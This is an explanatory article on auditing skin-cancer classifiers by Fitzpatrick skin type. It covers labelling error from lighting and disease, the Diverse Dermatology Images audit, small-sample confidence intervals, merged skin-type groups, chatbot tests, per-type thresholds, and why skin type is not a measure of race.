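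Combining the six types into three groups raises agreement but doesn't necessarily make the labels good. In the orthopaedic study, GPT-4o and the dermatologist agreed on light, medium or dark skin for 67% of the figures. But 81% of the figures showed light skin, so answering "light" every time would have matched more often. GPT-4o also rated skin 0.39 types darker on average than the dermatologist did. When the researchers ran it again on 200 figures, it gave the same type, out of six, for 69% of them. Newer models may be more consistent, but they will still have to rely on the same photographs.

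### What lighting, disease and body site do to the label

Lighting affects the labels people assign as well as calculated ones. Weir and colleagues photographed their patients' whole bodies twice, once in ordinary white light and once through polarising filters that remove glare. A rater who had matched the patients' skin to Monk shades in person did the same from the photographs at least four weeks later. On average, the rater chose shades 0.7 steps lighter from the white-light photographs than in person, and 0.15 steps darker from the polarised ones. If a clinic switched to a new camera system, its patients' recorded skin tones could shift even if their skin had not changed.

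Calculated labels can shift much further. In the Brazilian photographs, Alipour and colleagues found a patch of type I skin in shadow with an angle of −7°, which made it type V, and a patch of type V skin in bright light or flash with an angle of 59°, which made it type I. They argue that lighting distorts ITA more for dark skin, and the formula partly supports this. With b\* at 18, dimming the light so that L\* falls from 70 to 65 reduces the angle by about 8°, while a fall from 50 to 45 reduces it by about 15°. The effect is greatest for brown skin with a lightness near 50, roughly the average for the women of type V in Philadelphia and San Juan, and smaller for the very darkest skin.

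Colour casts can mislead in the same way. While testing GPT-4o, the orthopaedic researchers noticed that it classified pale skin under warm surgical lamps as a darker type. They rewrote its instructions to correct for this and for the brown antiseptic that surgeons paint on skin.

Disease can change the colour that an annotator is trying to judge. Kinyanjui and colleagues dropped 62 of the 198 diseases in their collection of ordinary photographs, including some where the skin was too scarred to tell healthy areas from diseased ones. In Fitzpatrick 17k, the disease with the darkest average label is pityriasis rubra pilaris, at 4.25. It turns large areas of skin orange-red, so annotators may have mistaken some of the rash for a darker complexion, though the atlases may also include more dark-skinned patients with this disease. Mislabelling a rash this way is especially a problem for an audit,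 because the skin type label then depends partly on the diagnosis the classifier is meant to predict.

Accuracy also depends on the part of the body photographed. The crowd's accuracy in New York varied with the site of the lesion, and the rater who matched Monk shades from whole-body photographs did worst on the soles of the feet. Kinyanjui's team excluded several diseases of the palms and soles because skin there is a poor guide to a person's colour elsewhere. But melanomas in dark-skinned people often grow in places that get little sun, such as the sole. A photograph of a melanoma there shows some of the patient's palest skin, so an annotator who sees nothing else may put the patient in too light a group, and the audit of dark skin then loses one of its few cancers.

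## What have audits by Fitzpatrick type found, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Most audits have found that classifiers do worse on dark skin than on light skin, though some studies have found no gap or better performance on dark skin. The best-known audit found very large gaps, but it included only 48 cancers on skin of types V and VI, and two thirds of those were rare kinds. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size.

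### The Diverse Dermatology Images audit

Until 2022 there was no public collection of biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced one, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), drawn from the records of Stanford's clinics. Its 656 photographs show lesions that doctors biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so every diagnosis rests on a tissue sample. Clinic staff photographed each lesion from about six inches away, usually with a smartphone.

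The team started with patients whose records gave their race or ethnicity as Black, Hispanic or Latino, then took each patient's Fitzpatrick type from the notes of an in-person visit. Two dermatologists checked the type against the photographs and disagreed with the notes less than 1% of the time. The reviewers' access to the notes probably explains much of this agreement, because dermatologists who see only a photograph agree far less often.

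For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the team looked for one with the same diagnosis on type I or II skin. The two patients had to be the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed within the same three-year period, so that the phone cameras were similar. When no such patient existed, the team accepted a similar diagnosis, such as a different non-melanoma skin cancer. This gave 208 images of types I–II, with 49 cancers, and 207 images of types V–VI, with 48. The team did not match the other 241 images, which were of types III–IV.

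Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers. ModelDerm was trained mostly on ordinary photographs of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm was the team's own version of a well-known 2017 program. HAM 10000 is named after its training set of 10,015 dermoscopic images, which Kalb and colleagues think has no skin darker than type III. The team kept the thresholds that had worked best on each program's original test images, as a company selling the program would. Three dermatologists also judged every photograph, and the team used their majority vote as their answer.

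| | ROC-AUC, original test | ROC-AUC, all of DDI | ROC-AUC, I–II | ROC-AUC, V–VI | Sensitivity, I–II | Sensitivity, V–VI | Specificity, I–II | Specificity, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% | 75% | 89% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% | 38% | 68% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% | 99% | 99% |
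| Dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 84% | 40% | 60% | 79% |

All three classifiers did much worse on DDI than on their original test images, even on light skin. This is partly because DDI is a hard test. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that is obviously harmless, so the benign lesions in DDI are mostly ones that looked suspicious. Big drops on new images are also common in this field. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), the best program in a 2019 competition scored 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety seen in clinics.

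On dark skin, DeepDerm flagged 23% of the cancers and 32% of the benign lesions, so it could not tell them apart. HAM 10000 missed nearly every cancer on both light and dark skin, so comparing only its sensitivity between the two groups would have shown no disadvantage for dark skin.

ModelDerm, DeepDerm and the dermatologists all had lower sensitivity and higher specificity on dark skin, meaning they flagged a smaller share of both cancerous and benign lesions. Group B in the first section's invented table showed the same pattern, but in that table both groups had the same ROC-AUC. Here ROC-AUC was lower on dark skin, so a lower threshold could narrow the gap in sensitivity only by adding more false alarms than light-skinned patients would get for the same benefit.

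The paper's text gives the dermatologists' sensitivity as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark skin, but the table gives 84% and 40%. The table's figures are probably right, because they fit the p-value printed beside the figures in the text. The dermatologists saw only photographs, without the patient's history or a chance to examine the skin, and Daneshjou and colleagues make no claim about how well dermatologists do in practice. They are concerned that developers often train classifiers on diagnoses that dermatologists made from photographs. If those diagnoses are less accurate for dark skin, the classifiers learn the errors.

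### Training on the new images

The team then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 by continuing their training on a small set of new images, a random 60% of DDI. They used another 20% to choose which version of each model to keep and tested on the last 20%, repeating the process with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average ROC-AUC rose to 0.72 on types I–II and 0.74 on types V–VI, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. This closed the gap between light and dark skin, and both programs now did better than the dermatologists on dark skin.

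Before that, the team had tried three training methods designed to even out a model's performance across groups, using only DeepDerm's original images. The ROC-AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. Those images had no skin-type labels, so the team grouped them by source instead, which gave the methods little chance to correct for skin tone.

The fine-tuning result shows that these programs could learn to do about as well on dark skin as on light skin. It doesn't show that a lack of dark skin in the original training data caused the whole gap, because the new images added rare diseases and smartphone photographs, and HAM 10000 had been trained only on dermoscopic images. The test sets were small, with about ten cancers per group in each split. Because the test images came from the same clinics as the training images, and perhaps sometimes from the same patients (DDI's 656 images show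 570 people), a fine-tuned program might do worse at another hospital.

Some papers quote lower overall figures for the same audit, taken from the team's first report. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021) covered 440 images, only 25 of which showed types III–IV, and gave overall ROC-AUCs of 0.60, 0.53 and 0.65. The results for types I–II and V–VI were the same in both versions because those images did not change.

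### Different cancers in the two groups

The matching did not work equally well for all diagnoses. Daneshjou and colleagues counted a disease as uncommon if fewer than 1 person in 10,000 gets it. By that standard, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other 32 were uncommon cancers such as Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that appears in the skin. The classifiers' training data contained few examples of these diseases on any skin colour.

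The published percentages are enough to work out how many cancers of each kind each classifier caught.

| Cancers caught | Common, I–II | Common, V–VI | Uncommon, I–II | Uncommon, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 19 of 42 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 32 |
| DeepDerm | 30 of 42 | 5 of 16 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 32 |
| Dermatologists | 39 of 42 | 10 of 16 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 32 |

The dermatologists caught about 28% of uncommon cancers in both groups. Their overall detection rate differed between the groups because they caught different shares of the common cancers, and because the dark-skinned group had far more of the uncommon cancers, which the dermatologists usually missed.

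A simple calculation can remove the effect of the different mix of cancers. If 42 of every 49 cancers on dark skin had been common ones, as on light skin, and the share of each kind caught had stayed the same, sensitivity on dark skin would have been about 29% instead of 23% for DeepDerm, 22% instead of 12% for ModelDerm, and 58% instead of 40% for the dermatologists. The gap between light and dark skin would have shrunk from 44 to 26 percentage points for the dermatologists, and from 46 to 40 for DeepDerm. The mix of diseases therefore accounts for a good part of the dermatologists' gap but little of DeepDerm's. These estimates depend heavily on just 16 common cancers on dark skin.

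The results were similar when measured by ROC-AUC. On common diseases alone, DeepDerm scored 0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark skin, and HAM 10000 scored 0.75 and 0.62. ModelDerm scored 0.68 and 0.70, so it no longer did worse on dark skin.

Studies outside DDI have also found that the mix of diseases can matter more than patient demographics. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Google researchers tested a program for diagnosing skin conditions on two sets of images from new sources. Its errors were associated with several types of skin condition but not with demographic factors. Resampling one set to match the mix of conditions in the development data raised the program's accuracy from 71% to 79%.

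This problem most affects comparisons between two different studies. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Dowie, 2025), a review, describes a test in Uganda in which a program correctly diagnosed 17% of patients with type VI skin, compared with 69.9% on light skin. But the 69.9% came from the program's own training results. Results on DDI show that such a figure can fall far on new images of light skin, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure bias. In Uganda the program correctly diagnosed 80% of dermatitis cases but no fungal infections, so a clinic with more dermatitis would have reported a much better result for the same skin type.

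Skin type can also stand in for something visible in the image, such as the contrast between a lesion and the skin around it. Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, trained three models to outline lesions. Fitzpatrick group was only weakly related to the quality of the outlines, with correlations mostly below 0.2, but the models made more errors when the lesion was close in colour to the surrounding skin, which can happen on pale or dark skin. Most of the images were of types I and II, though, so the study had little ability to detect an effect of dark skin.

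### How precise a result from 48 cancers can be

DeepDerm caught 11 of the 48 cancers on dark skin, or 23%. Another 48 patients with dark skin would have given a somewhat different number, and a confidence interval estimates how different. For a proportion p measured on n cases, a common formula for the 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

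For p = 11/48 and n = 48, this gives about 0.249 ± 0.116, or 13% to 37%. For light skin, where DeepDerm caught 34 of 49 cancers, the interval is about 55% to 80%. The intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the 46 points in the table.

The ROC-AUC gaps are less certain. DeepDerm's intervals for light skin (0.50 to 0.71) and dark skin (0.41 to 0.58) overlap, as do those of the other two classifiers. Judging by the width of the intervals, only HAM 10000's gap of 0.15 is clearly larger than chance would often produce.

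DDI is too small to detect moderate gaps reliably. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin, a gap that would matter a great deal to patients. An audit with DDI's 49 cancers on light skin and 48 on dark skin would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Finding it four times out of five would take about 290 cancers in each group. If an audit of DDI's size finds no significant gap, that does not show that the classifier is fair.

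DDI also contains only lesions that a doctor decided to biopsy, so it leaves out any cancer on dark skin that doctors overlooked, and those are the cancers for which a good classifier would be most useful.

### Accuracy experiments on Fitzpatrick 17k

Groh and colleagues also used Fitzpatrick 17k, their collection of atlas photographs, to test how a program's training images affect its accuracy on different skin types. They took a network already trained to recognise everyday objects and taught it to identify which of 114 skin conditions a photograph showed. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

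They trained it three times, each time on images of two neighbouring types, and tested it on the other four. In a fourth run they trained it on a random selection of all types. The table shows how often it named the right condition.

| Trained on | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Types III–IV | 6,089 | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
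| Types V–VI | 2,168 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |
| Random selection | 12,751 | 15.8% | 16.9% | 22.2% | 24.1% | 28.9% | 15.5% |

In each of the first three rows, the network did best on the skin types closest to those in its training images. The network trained on types I and II, for example, did steadily worse from type III to type VI. These results are the main evidence that a program trained mostly on light skin will do worse on dark skin.

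The last row fits that explanation less well. The random selection had far more images of types I and II than of types V and VI, yet the network was most accurate on type V and had similarly low accuracy on types I and VI. Groh and colleagues found no consistent pattern by skin type in this run or in three other tests that mixed the types.

Differences in disease probably contribute to both results. The average skin type varies a lot between conditions, and is as low as 1.77 for one form of basal cell carcinoma, so images of type V skin may show conditions that are easier to identify. A network trained on types I and II learns the conditions common in those images. Type III images are more likely than type VI images to show the same conditions, so part of the apparent effect of similar skin may come from similar diseases.

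The diagnoses in the collection are also unreliable, since few if any have been confirmed by biopsy. A dermatologist who checked 504 images for Groh and colleagues judged 3.4% to be wrongly labelled. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a later project involving Groh, collected 496,377 yes-or-no judgements from 933 medical crowd workers and put label errors at 32%. The two checks probably applied different standards. *CleanPatrick* also identified 21% of the images as near-duplicates. If copies of one picture land in both the training and test sets, the network can get the answer right by recognising the picture.

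The experiment provides little evidence about cancer in particular, because only 2,263 of the photographs show malignant lesions, and about 60 of those are of type VI skin.

### A pooled estimate of the gap

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined results from 18 studies published between 2020 and 2025, six of which reported performance by skin tone. The pooled ROC-AUC was 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. This means that, given one malignant and one benign image, the programs rank the malignant one lower 11 times in 100 for lighter skin and 18 times in 100 for darker skin.

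This is the most widely based estimate available, but there are reasons to doubt its size. Tjiu and Lu list the DDI audit as a test of one program on 1,850 images with a ROC-AUC of 0.90. The audit actually used 656 images, and its classifiers had ROC-AUCs between 0.56 and 0.67. DDI is one of the six studies in the skin-tone comparison, so if the wrong figures were used there, the pooled result is wrong too. Tjiu and Lu's summary also lists another of the six as reporting only accuracy, not ROC-AUC.

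The skin type data also vary in quality. Where a study didn't report skin types, Tjiu and Lu accepted descriptions such as "Asian", or inferred a type from the country if its population was well documented. For example, they took Taiwan to be roughly types III–IV, although their dividing line between groups falls between those two types. They say their pooled comparison includes only studies with verifiable results for each group, but their table marks the skin-tone data in two of those six studies as proxies.

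The gap is in the same direction in DDI and in several smaller studies. The −0.07 is better read as a rough sign of a gap than as a measurement of its size.

### What merging the types does

Because the data include few dark-skinned patients, auditors often combine types I–III into "light" and IV–VI into "dark". Tjiu and Lu do this, and so does Dowie. The merged group has more cancers, so its confidence interval is narrower, but the result can be misleading in several ways.

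Most of a merged "dark" group is usually type IV. Among the malignant images of types IV–VI in Fitzpatrick 17k, 59% are type IV, 29% are type V and 12% are type VI. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of cancers on type IV skin, 70% on type V and 50% on type VI. With that mix, its sensitivity for the merged group is

0.59 × 80% + 0.29 × 70% + 0.12 × 50% ≈ 74%

A reader would see 74% and have no idea that the classifier misses half the cancers in the darkest group.

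DDI shows the same effect with real data. ModelDerm's sensitivity was 41% on types I–II and 12% on types V–VI. The overall figures imply that it caught about half of the cancers on types III–IV, more than on light skin, perhaps because its training images included many Asian patients. If Daneshjou and colleagues had compared types I–II with all the other types combined, sensitivity would have been 41% against about 34%.

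Merging types can also make labelling errors more damaging. Annotators have particular trouble telling types III and IV apart, so if the groups are split between those two types, every such mistake puts a patient in the wrong group. DDI's main comparison leaves out types III–IV, so a label that is off by one type mostly moves a patient into or out of the excluded group.

A merged label can hide which skin types a study included. Dowie's review describes a 2021 experiment as comparing types I–III with types IV–VI, but Aggarwal's paper on the experiment, *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, defined the darker group as types IV and V. A reader of the review would think that the result, 60% accuracy for melanoma on lighter skin and 53% on darker skin, also covered type VI.

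Shah and colleagues tested whether coarse skin-type groups also harm the models trained on them. They combined images from DDI and Fitzpatrick 17k and trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. They trained each network on 165 images and tested it on 50 images from each of three groups (I–II, III–IV and V–VI), half of them malignant. They repeated the procedure 20 times with different splits.

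| Training images | ROC-AUC, I–II | ROC-AUC, III–IV | ROC-AUC, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Only the group being tested | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Types I–IV merged | 0.84 | 0.86 | – |

For types I–II and III–IV, networks trained on a single group did better on that group than the balanced network, and the difference between the best and worst group fell from 0.10 to 0.06. Merging types I–IV in training cancelled most of the improvement, though the decline was statistically significant only for types I–II. Shah and colleagues conclude that coarse labels can harm performance, and that the Fitzpatrick scale's coarse treatment of dark skin is therefore a reason to replace it. The second conclusion is an inference, because they merged only the lighter types. DDI groups types V and VI together, so they could not test whether separating them would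 help.

Their balanced network did best on the darkest skin, the reverse of the DDI result, even though some of the images were the same. It may have helped that they trained the network on equal numbers of images from each group, and that they narrowed the task. The rare cancers were gone, and nearly all the malignant images from Fitzpatrick 17k showed basal or squamous cell carcinoma. The result is also fragile, because there were only 216 usable images of types V–VI. The 20 repetitions reshuffled those same images, so the small variation between runs doesn't show how the network would do on new patients.

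### Chatbots and phone apps

Recent audits have begun to test multimodal models, which accept images as well as text and can discuss a photograph in ordinary language. People can already show a chatbot a picture of a worrying mole.

Dowie reports a 2025 study that tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images. Its sensitivity for melanoma was 100% on types I–II (confidence interval 57% to 100%), 29% on types III–IV (8% to 64%) and 43% on types V–VI (16% to 75%). These very wide intervals fit counts of 5 out of 5, 2 out of 7 and 3 out of 7, so the comparison is probably based on only 19 melanomas. The model's overall accuracy on the melanoma task was 71% on types I–II and 42% on types V–VI. These figures come from more images and are better evidence of a gap.

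Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested GPT-4o and three phone apps on 102 images from DDI, with 17 cancers in each of the three skin-type groups. GPT-4o recognised 9 of the 17 cancers as malignant on types I–II, 12 on types III–IV and 9 on types V–VI. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 17 is about 31% to 74%, so the equal scores on the lightest and darkest skin are weak evidence of equal performance. One app, Rash Detector, did worst on light skin, catching 3 of 17 cancers. Across all four programs, sensitivity was 43% on types I–II, 56% on types III–IV and 41% on types V–VI, and the differences were not statistically significant. The programs were poor at naming the exact diagnosis for all groups, with 25% correct on types I–II and 18% on types V–VI.

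Some developers now train models to reduce the gap. Shen, Chen and colleagues built a model that uses different internal components for different skin tones (*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, 2025). They tested it on 3,333 Fitzpatrick 17k images of the ten most common diseases.

| | Accuracy, type V | Accuracy, type VI |
|---|---|---|
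| SkinGPT-R1 | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (Google) | 30.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 30.6% | 26.0% |

SkinGPT-R1 was least accurate on type I, at 41.4%. On DDI, Shen and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in worst-group accuracy over an older medical model, LLaVA-Med. The increase was from 1.4% to 7.1%, so the better model was still wrong more than nine times out of ten on its worst group. LLaVA-Med's 1.4%, on types V–VI, amounts to about three correct answers.

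GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to how today's chatbots perform. Tests of newer models on the same images will still include too few dark-skinned patients with cancer.

### How wrong labels change a gap

Small samples make results noisy. Labelling errors usually push them in one direction, towards a smaller gap.

Imagine that a classifier catches 80% of cancers on light skin and 60% on dark skin, but a fifth of the patients in each labelled group really belong to the other. The auditor would measure:

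- light group: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%
- dark group: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

The true gap of 20 points appears as 12. In general, if a share a of the light group and a share b of the dark group are in the wrong place,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here that is 20 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 12. An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation, since 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Testing more patients does not help, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

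The measured gap can shrink even more when dark skin is rare. In the previous section's invented collection, two thirds of the images in the "dark" group showed light skin, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 7.

The formula works only if labelling errors are unrelated to whether the classifier catches the cancer, and bad lighting can affect both. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of cancers in well-lit photographs and 50% in underexposed ones, regardless of skin tone. If annotators mistake underexposed light skin for dark skin, and such photographs make up half of the "dark" group while all the others are well lit, the auditor will measure 80% for light skin and 65% for dark skin, a 15-point gap caused entirely by the lighting.

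DDI is less prone to these errors than most audits because its types came from clinic visits and its main comparison leaves out the middle of the scale. Audits that use crowd labels or colour calculations are more prone to these errors and rarely correct for them.

### A separate threshold for each type

One proposed remedy is to give each Fitzpatrick type its own threshold. In *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, Stothers and colleagues tried this with programs that mark which pixels of a photograph show psoriasis. They scored each program with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the area the program marked and the area an expert marked, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

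For types I to V, a single threshold worked about as well as separate ones. For type VI, the best threshold was much lower, and using it raised one network's score from 0.475 to 0.590. Two other networks improved by 18% and 11%. But the collection had only 16 images of type VI skin. The team used 30% of the images to choose the thresholds and 40% to test them, so they probably chose the type VI threshold on about five images and tested it on about six.

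Setting a separate threshold for each group suits outlining rashes better than detecting cancer. When a program outlines a rash, each group has one threshold that gives the best match, and using it harms no one. In cancer detection, a lower threshold catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary biopsies. Stothers and colleagues also note that if cancer is more common in one group than in another, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect classifier to have equal error rates in both groups and also give scores that mean the same level of risk in both.

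Changing the threshold also can't help a program whose scores don't separate cancers from benign lesions. DeepDerm's ROC-AUC on types V–VI was 0.50, so at any threshold it would have flagged cancers and benign lesions at about the same rate.

Separate thresholds, like the group-specific networks that Shah and colleagues trained, also require knowing each patient's type whenever the program is used. Stothers and colleagues suggest letting a program assign the types, but the source they cite does not support the 95% accuracy figure they rely on. Suppose a lower threshold for dark skin raises sensitivity there from 60% to 80%, but the labeling program misclassifies a fifth of dark-skinned patients as light. Those patients keep the old threshold and its 60% sensitivity, so sensitivity for all dark-skinned patients is 76%. An audit that used the same labels would count these patients as light-skinned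 and so overstate sensitivity for dark skin. Light-skinned patients labeled as dark would get more false alarms.

Even accurate clinical types could be the wrong basis for a threshold. Anna and Ben, the invented patients with types II and IV, have the same shade of skin, so photographs of similar moles on their arms would look similar and get close scores. A system with a separate threshold for each clinical type could still refer Ben for a biopsy and reassure Anna, because they answered a question about sunburn differently.

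## Why does Fitzpatrick skin type not measure race?

Fitzpatrick type describes how a person's skin reacts to the sun, while race is a social classification. The two are related because dark skin burns less easily and societies use skin colour to assign race. In three studies from the United States, between 78% and 89% of Black participants had type V or VI. But many people of other races also have those types, and the Black people who don't have them differ from those who do.

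### What changes a person's race but not their type

A government or a researcher can change someone's recorded race by redesigning a form, without changing their skin type. Clara, an invented Brazilian woman, has light brown skin that burns a little and tans well, which makes her type IV. *Exploring the Impact of Individual UVB Radiation Levels on Serum 25-Hydroxyvitamin D* (Mendes, Hart and colleagues, 2020) lists the five categories on Brazilian official forms: White, Black, Pardo (brown or mixed), Indigenous and Yellow (of Asian descent). On such a form, Clara ticks Pardo.

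Clara then moves to Philadelphia and joins a study like the one by Sommers and colleagues. Their form offered Asian, Black, White, Native American, biracial or multiracial, and other, with separate Hispanic options for Black and White. Clara's skin still reacts to an hour of strong sun as it did in Brazil, but the form has no Pardo option, so she might tick Black, multiracial or other, and her new neighbours might disagree with her choice.

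Some study participants do not fit the usual race categories. In the study by Sommers and colleagues, 23 women called themselves *Trigueña*, a Puerto Rican term for someone who is neither Black nor White. The survey for *Self-reported pigmentary phenotypes and race are significant but incomplete predictors* (He, McCulloch and colleagues, 2014) first treated Latino as an ethnicity, separate from race. Latino participants in a pilot often answered the race question with "Other", so the team added Latino to the list of races. This change could affect a participant's recorded race but not their skin type.

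Skin type can also differ between people of the same race. Anna and Ben, the invented patients with types II and IV, could be siblings. Fitzpatrick designed the first four types to distinguish among White people, so for about its first ten years the scale was meant for only one race.

Skin type and race are easy to confuse because "white", "brown" and "black" name both skin colours and groups of people. Mendes and colleagues asked 135 Brazilian women for their race and their skin type separately, then renamed types I and II "white", III and IV "brown", and V and VI "black". Of the 79 women living in Brazil, 41 identified as White, 35 as Pardo and three as something else. Forty-eight of the 79 had "brown" skin types, so at least ten of those 48 identified as White.

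### Type and race in the same people

The table shows how the women in Philadelphia and San Juan differed by race in the skin types they chose. "Black" and "White" include Hispanic women, and "other identities" includes women who called themselves Trigueña, multiracial, Latina or Asian American.

| Type | Black | White | Other identities | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| II | 4 | 48 | 2 | 54 |
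| III | 22 | 98 | 23 | 143 |
| IV | 9 | 30 | 15 | 54 |
| V | 15 | 2 | 19 | 36 |
| VI | 128 | 1 | 9 | 138 |
| Total | 178 | 200 | 68 | 446 |

About 80% of the Black women (143 of 178) chose type V or VI, and 82% of the women who chose those types (143 of 174) were Black. Guessing the most common group for each woman's type would have been right for 77% of the women, compared with 45% for always guessing "White." So type was a fairly good guide to race in this study.

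The errors follow a pattern. Of the 35 Black women who chose types II to IV, 26 picked a description beginning with "fair". Of the 31 women in types V and VI who were not Black, 28 had other identities, and women with other identities outnumbered Black women in type V. Types V and VI leave out a fifth of the Black women, those who thought of their skin as fairer or more likely to burn. The rest therefore represent Black women less well than if a fifth had been left out at random.

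The 82% also depends on who took part. The share of people in types V and VI who are Black is

share = (p × s) ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of all participants who are Black, s is the share of Black participants in types V and VI, and f is the share of everyone else in those types. In this study p was 40%, s was 80% and f was 12%, which gives 82%. According to He and colleagues, Black people made up 12.6% of the U.S. population in the 2010 census. With that value of p and the same s and f, the share drops to about half. The match between type and race within each group is the same as before, but half the people in the darkest types are now not Black.

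The patients of Weir and colleagues in New York also fell into a fairly neat pattern.

| Type | White | Black | Asian | American Indian | Other | Hispanic (any race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| III | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IV | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| V | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| VI | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 33 patients of types I to III were White, 17 of the 21 patients of types V and VI were Black, and the ten patients of type IV came from five racial groups. These counts are not enough to equate types I to III with White, type IV with Hispanic or mixed, and types V and VI with Black. The study had only 19 Black, 4 Asian and 6 Hispanic patients, all from one cancer hospital, which is too few to show how much people within each group differ in skin type. The team also recruited roughly equal numbers of each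 type, so the table can't show how common a type is in any group.

### Asian and Latino people have every type

The survey by He and colleagues is much larger, with 3,386 adults. The team advertised it on social media pages for minority groups and handed out paper copies at churches and community events. Participants said how their skin reacts to half an hour outdoors without sunscreen, choosing from descriptions that mention only burning and tanning.

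| Race | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 97 | 222 | 301 | 219 | 126 | 56 |
| Black | 8 | 17 | 36 | 64 | 162 | 269 |
| Asian | 8 | 34 | 75 | 151 | 193 | 115 |
| Latino | 27 | 37 | 64 | 95 | 77 | 40 |
| Native American | 3 | 19 | 20 | 67 | 88 | 48 |
| Multiracial | 11 | 42 | 104 | 129 | 184 | 94 |

Every group included all six types. About 20% of the Asian participants had types I to III, and about 20% had type VI. No type accounted for more than 28% of the Latino participants. As in the other studies, most Black participants (78%) had type V or VI, but only 29% of the people with those types were Black. Guessing race from type in the same way as before would have been right 39% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing "White".

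The racial groups are very broad. "Asian" covers people from Japan to India, and *Racial Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type* (Ware, Dawson and colleagues, 2020) notes that Japanese women often describe themselves as type II. Sommers and colleagues cite a study of 350 people, nearly all Mexican American, in which 42% reported type II. In the survey by He and colleagues, only 11% of Latino participants did. The descriptions of the skin types were reworded in the Mexican American study, which may explain part of the difference.

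Culture also affects how people answer. Ware and colleagues describe a study in India, where many people value lighter skin and few sunbathe. The researchers replaced questions about tanning beds and sun exposure with questions about eye, hair and skin colour. A type from that questionnaire partly describes a person's appearance, so it is not quite the same as a type from Fitzpatrick's questions.

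Measuring skin colour with an instrument would not make racial groups easier to separate. In *Micropore closure time is longer following microneedle application to skin of color*, a study of how long tiny holes in the skin stay open for drugs to pass through, Ogunjimi, Carr and colleagues (2020) measured the upper-arm skin of 111 volunteers in Iowa. They sorted the volunteers into three bands by lightness (L\*). The darkest band had 20 Black, 3 Asian and 3 Latino people. The lightest had 12 White people and 13 others, 8 of them Asian. The middle band had 60 people from all six groups in the study. Even from an accurate reading in that band, you could infer almost nothing about a person's race, except that the person is probably not Black.

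### How dermatologists use the scale to describe race

Ware and colleagues surveyed 140 dermatologists and trainees, most of them at universities, about how they use Fitzpatrick type in patient notes. Of these, 31% used it to describe race or ethnicity, 47% to describe untanned skin colour, and 22% for both. The paper leaves unclear whether the 22% are included in the other two figures, so the share who used type to describe race or ethnicity is either 31% or 53%. The team recruited through an email list and at a meeting of the Skin of Color Society and could not calculate a response rate, so other dermatologists may answer differently. Two of the researchers, who were medical students, also reported often seeing doctors record a type as a stand-in for race when the patient was not having light treatment.

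Ware and colleagues think the habit arose because dermatology had no other widely used way to describe skin colour that suited everyone.

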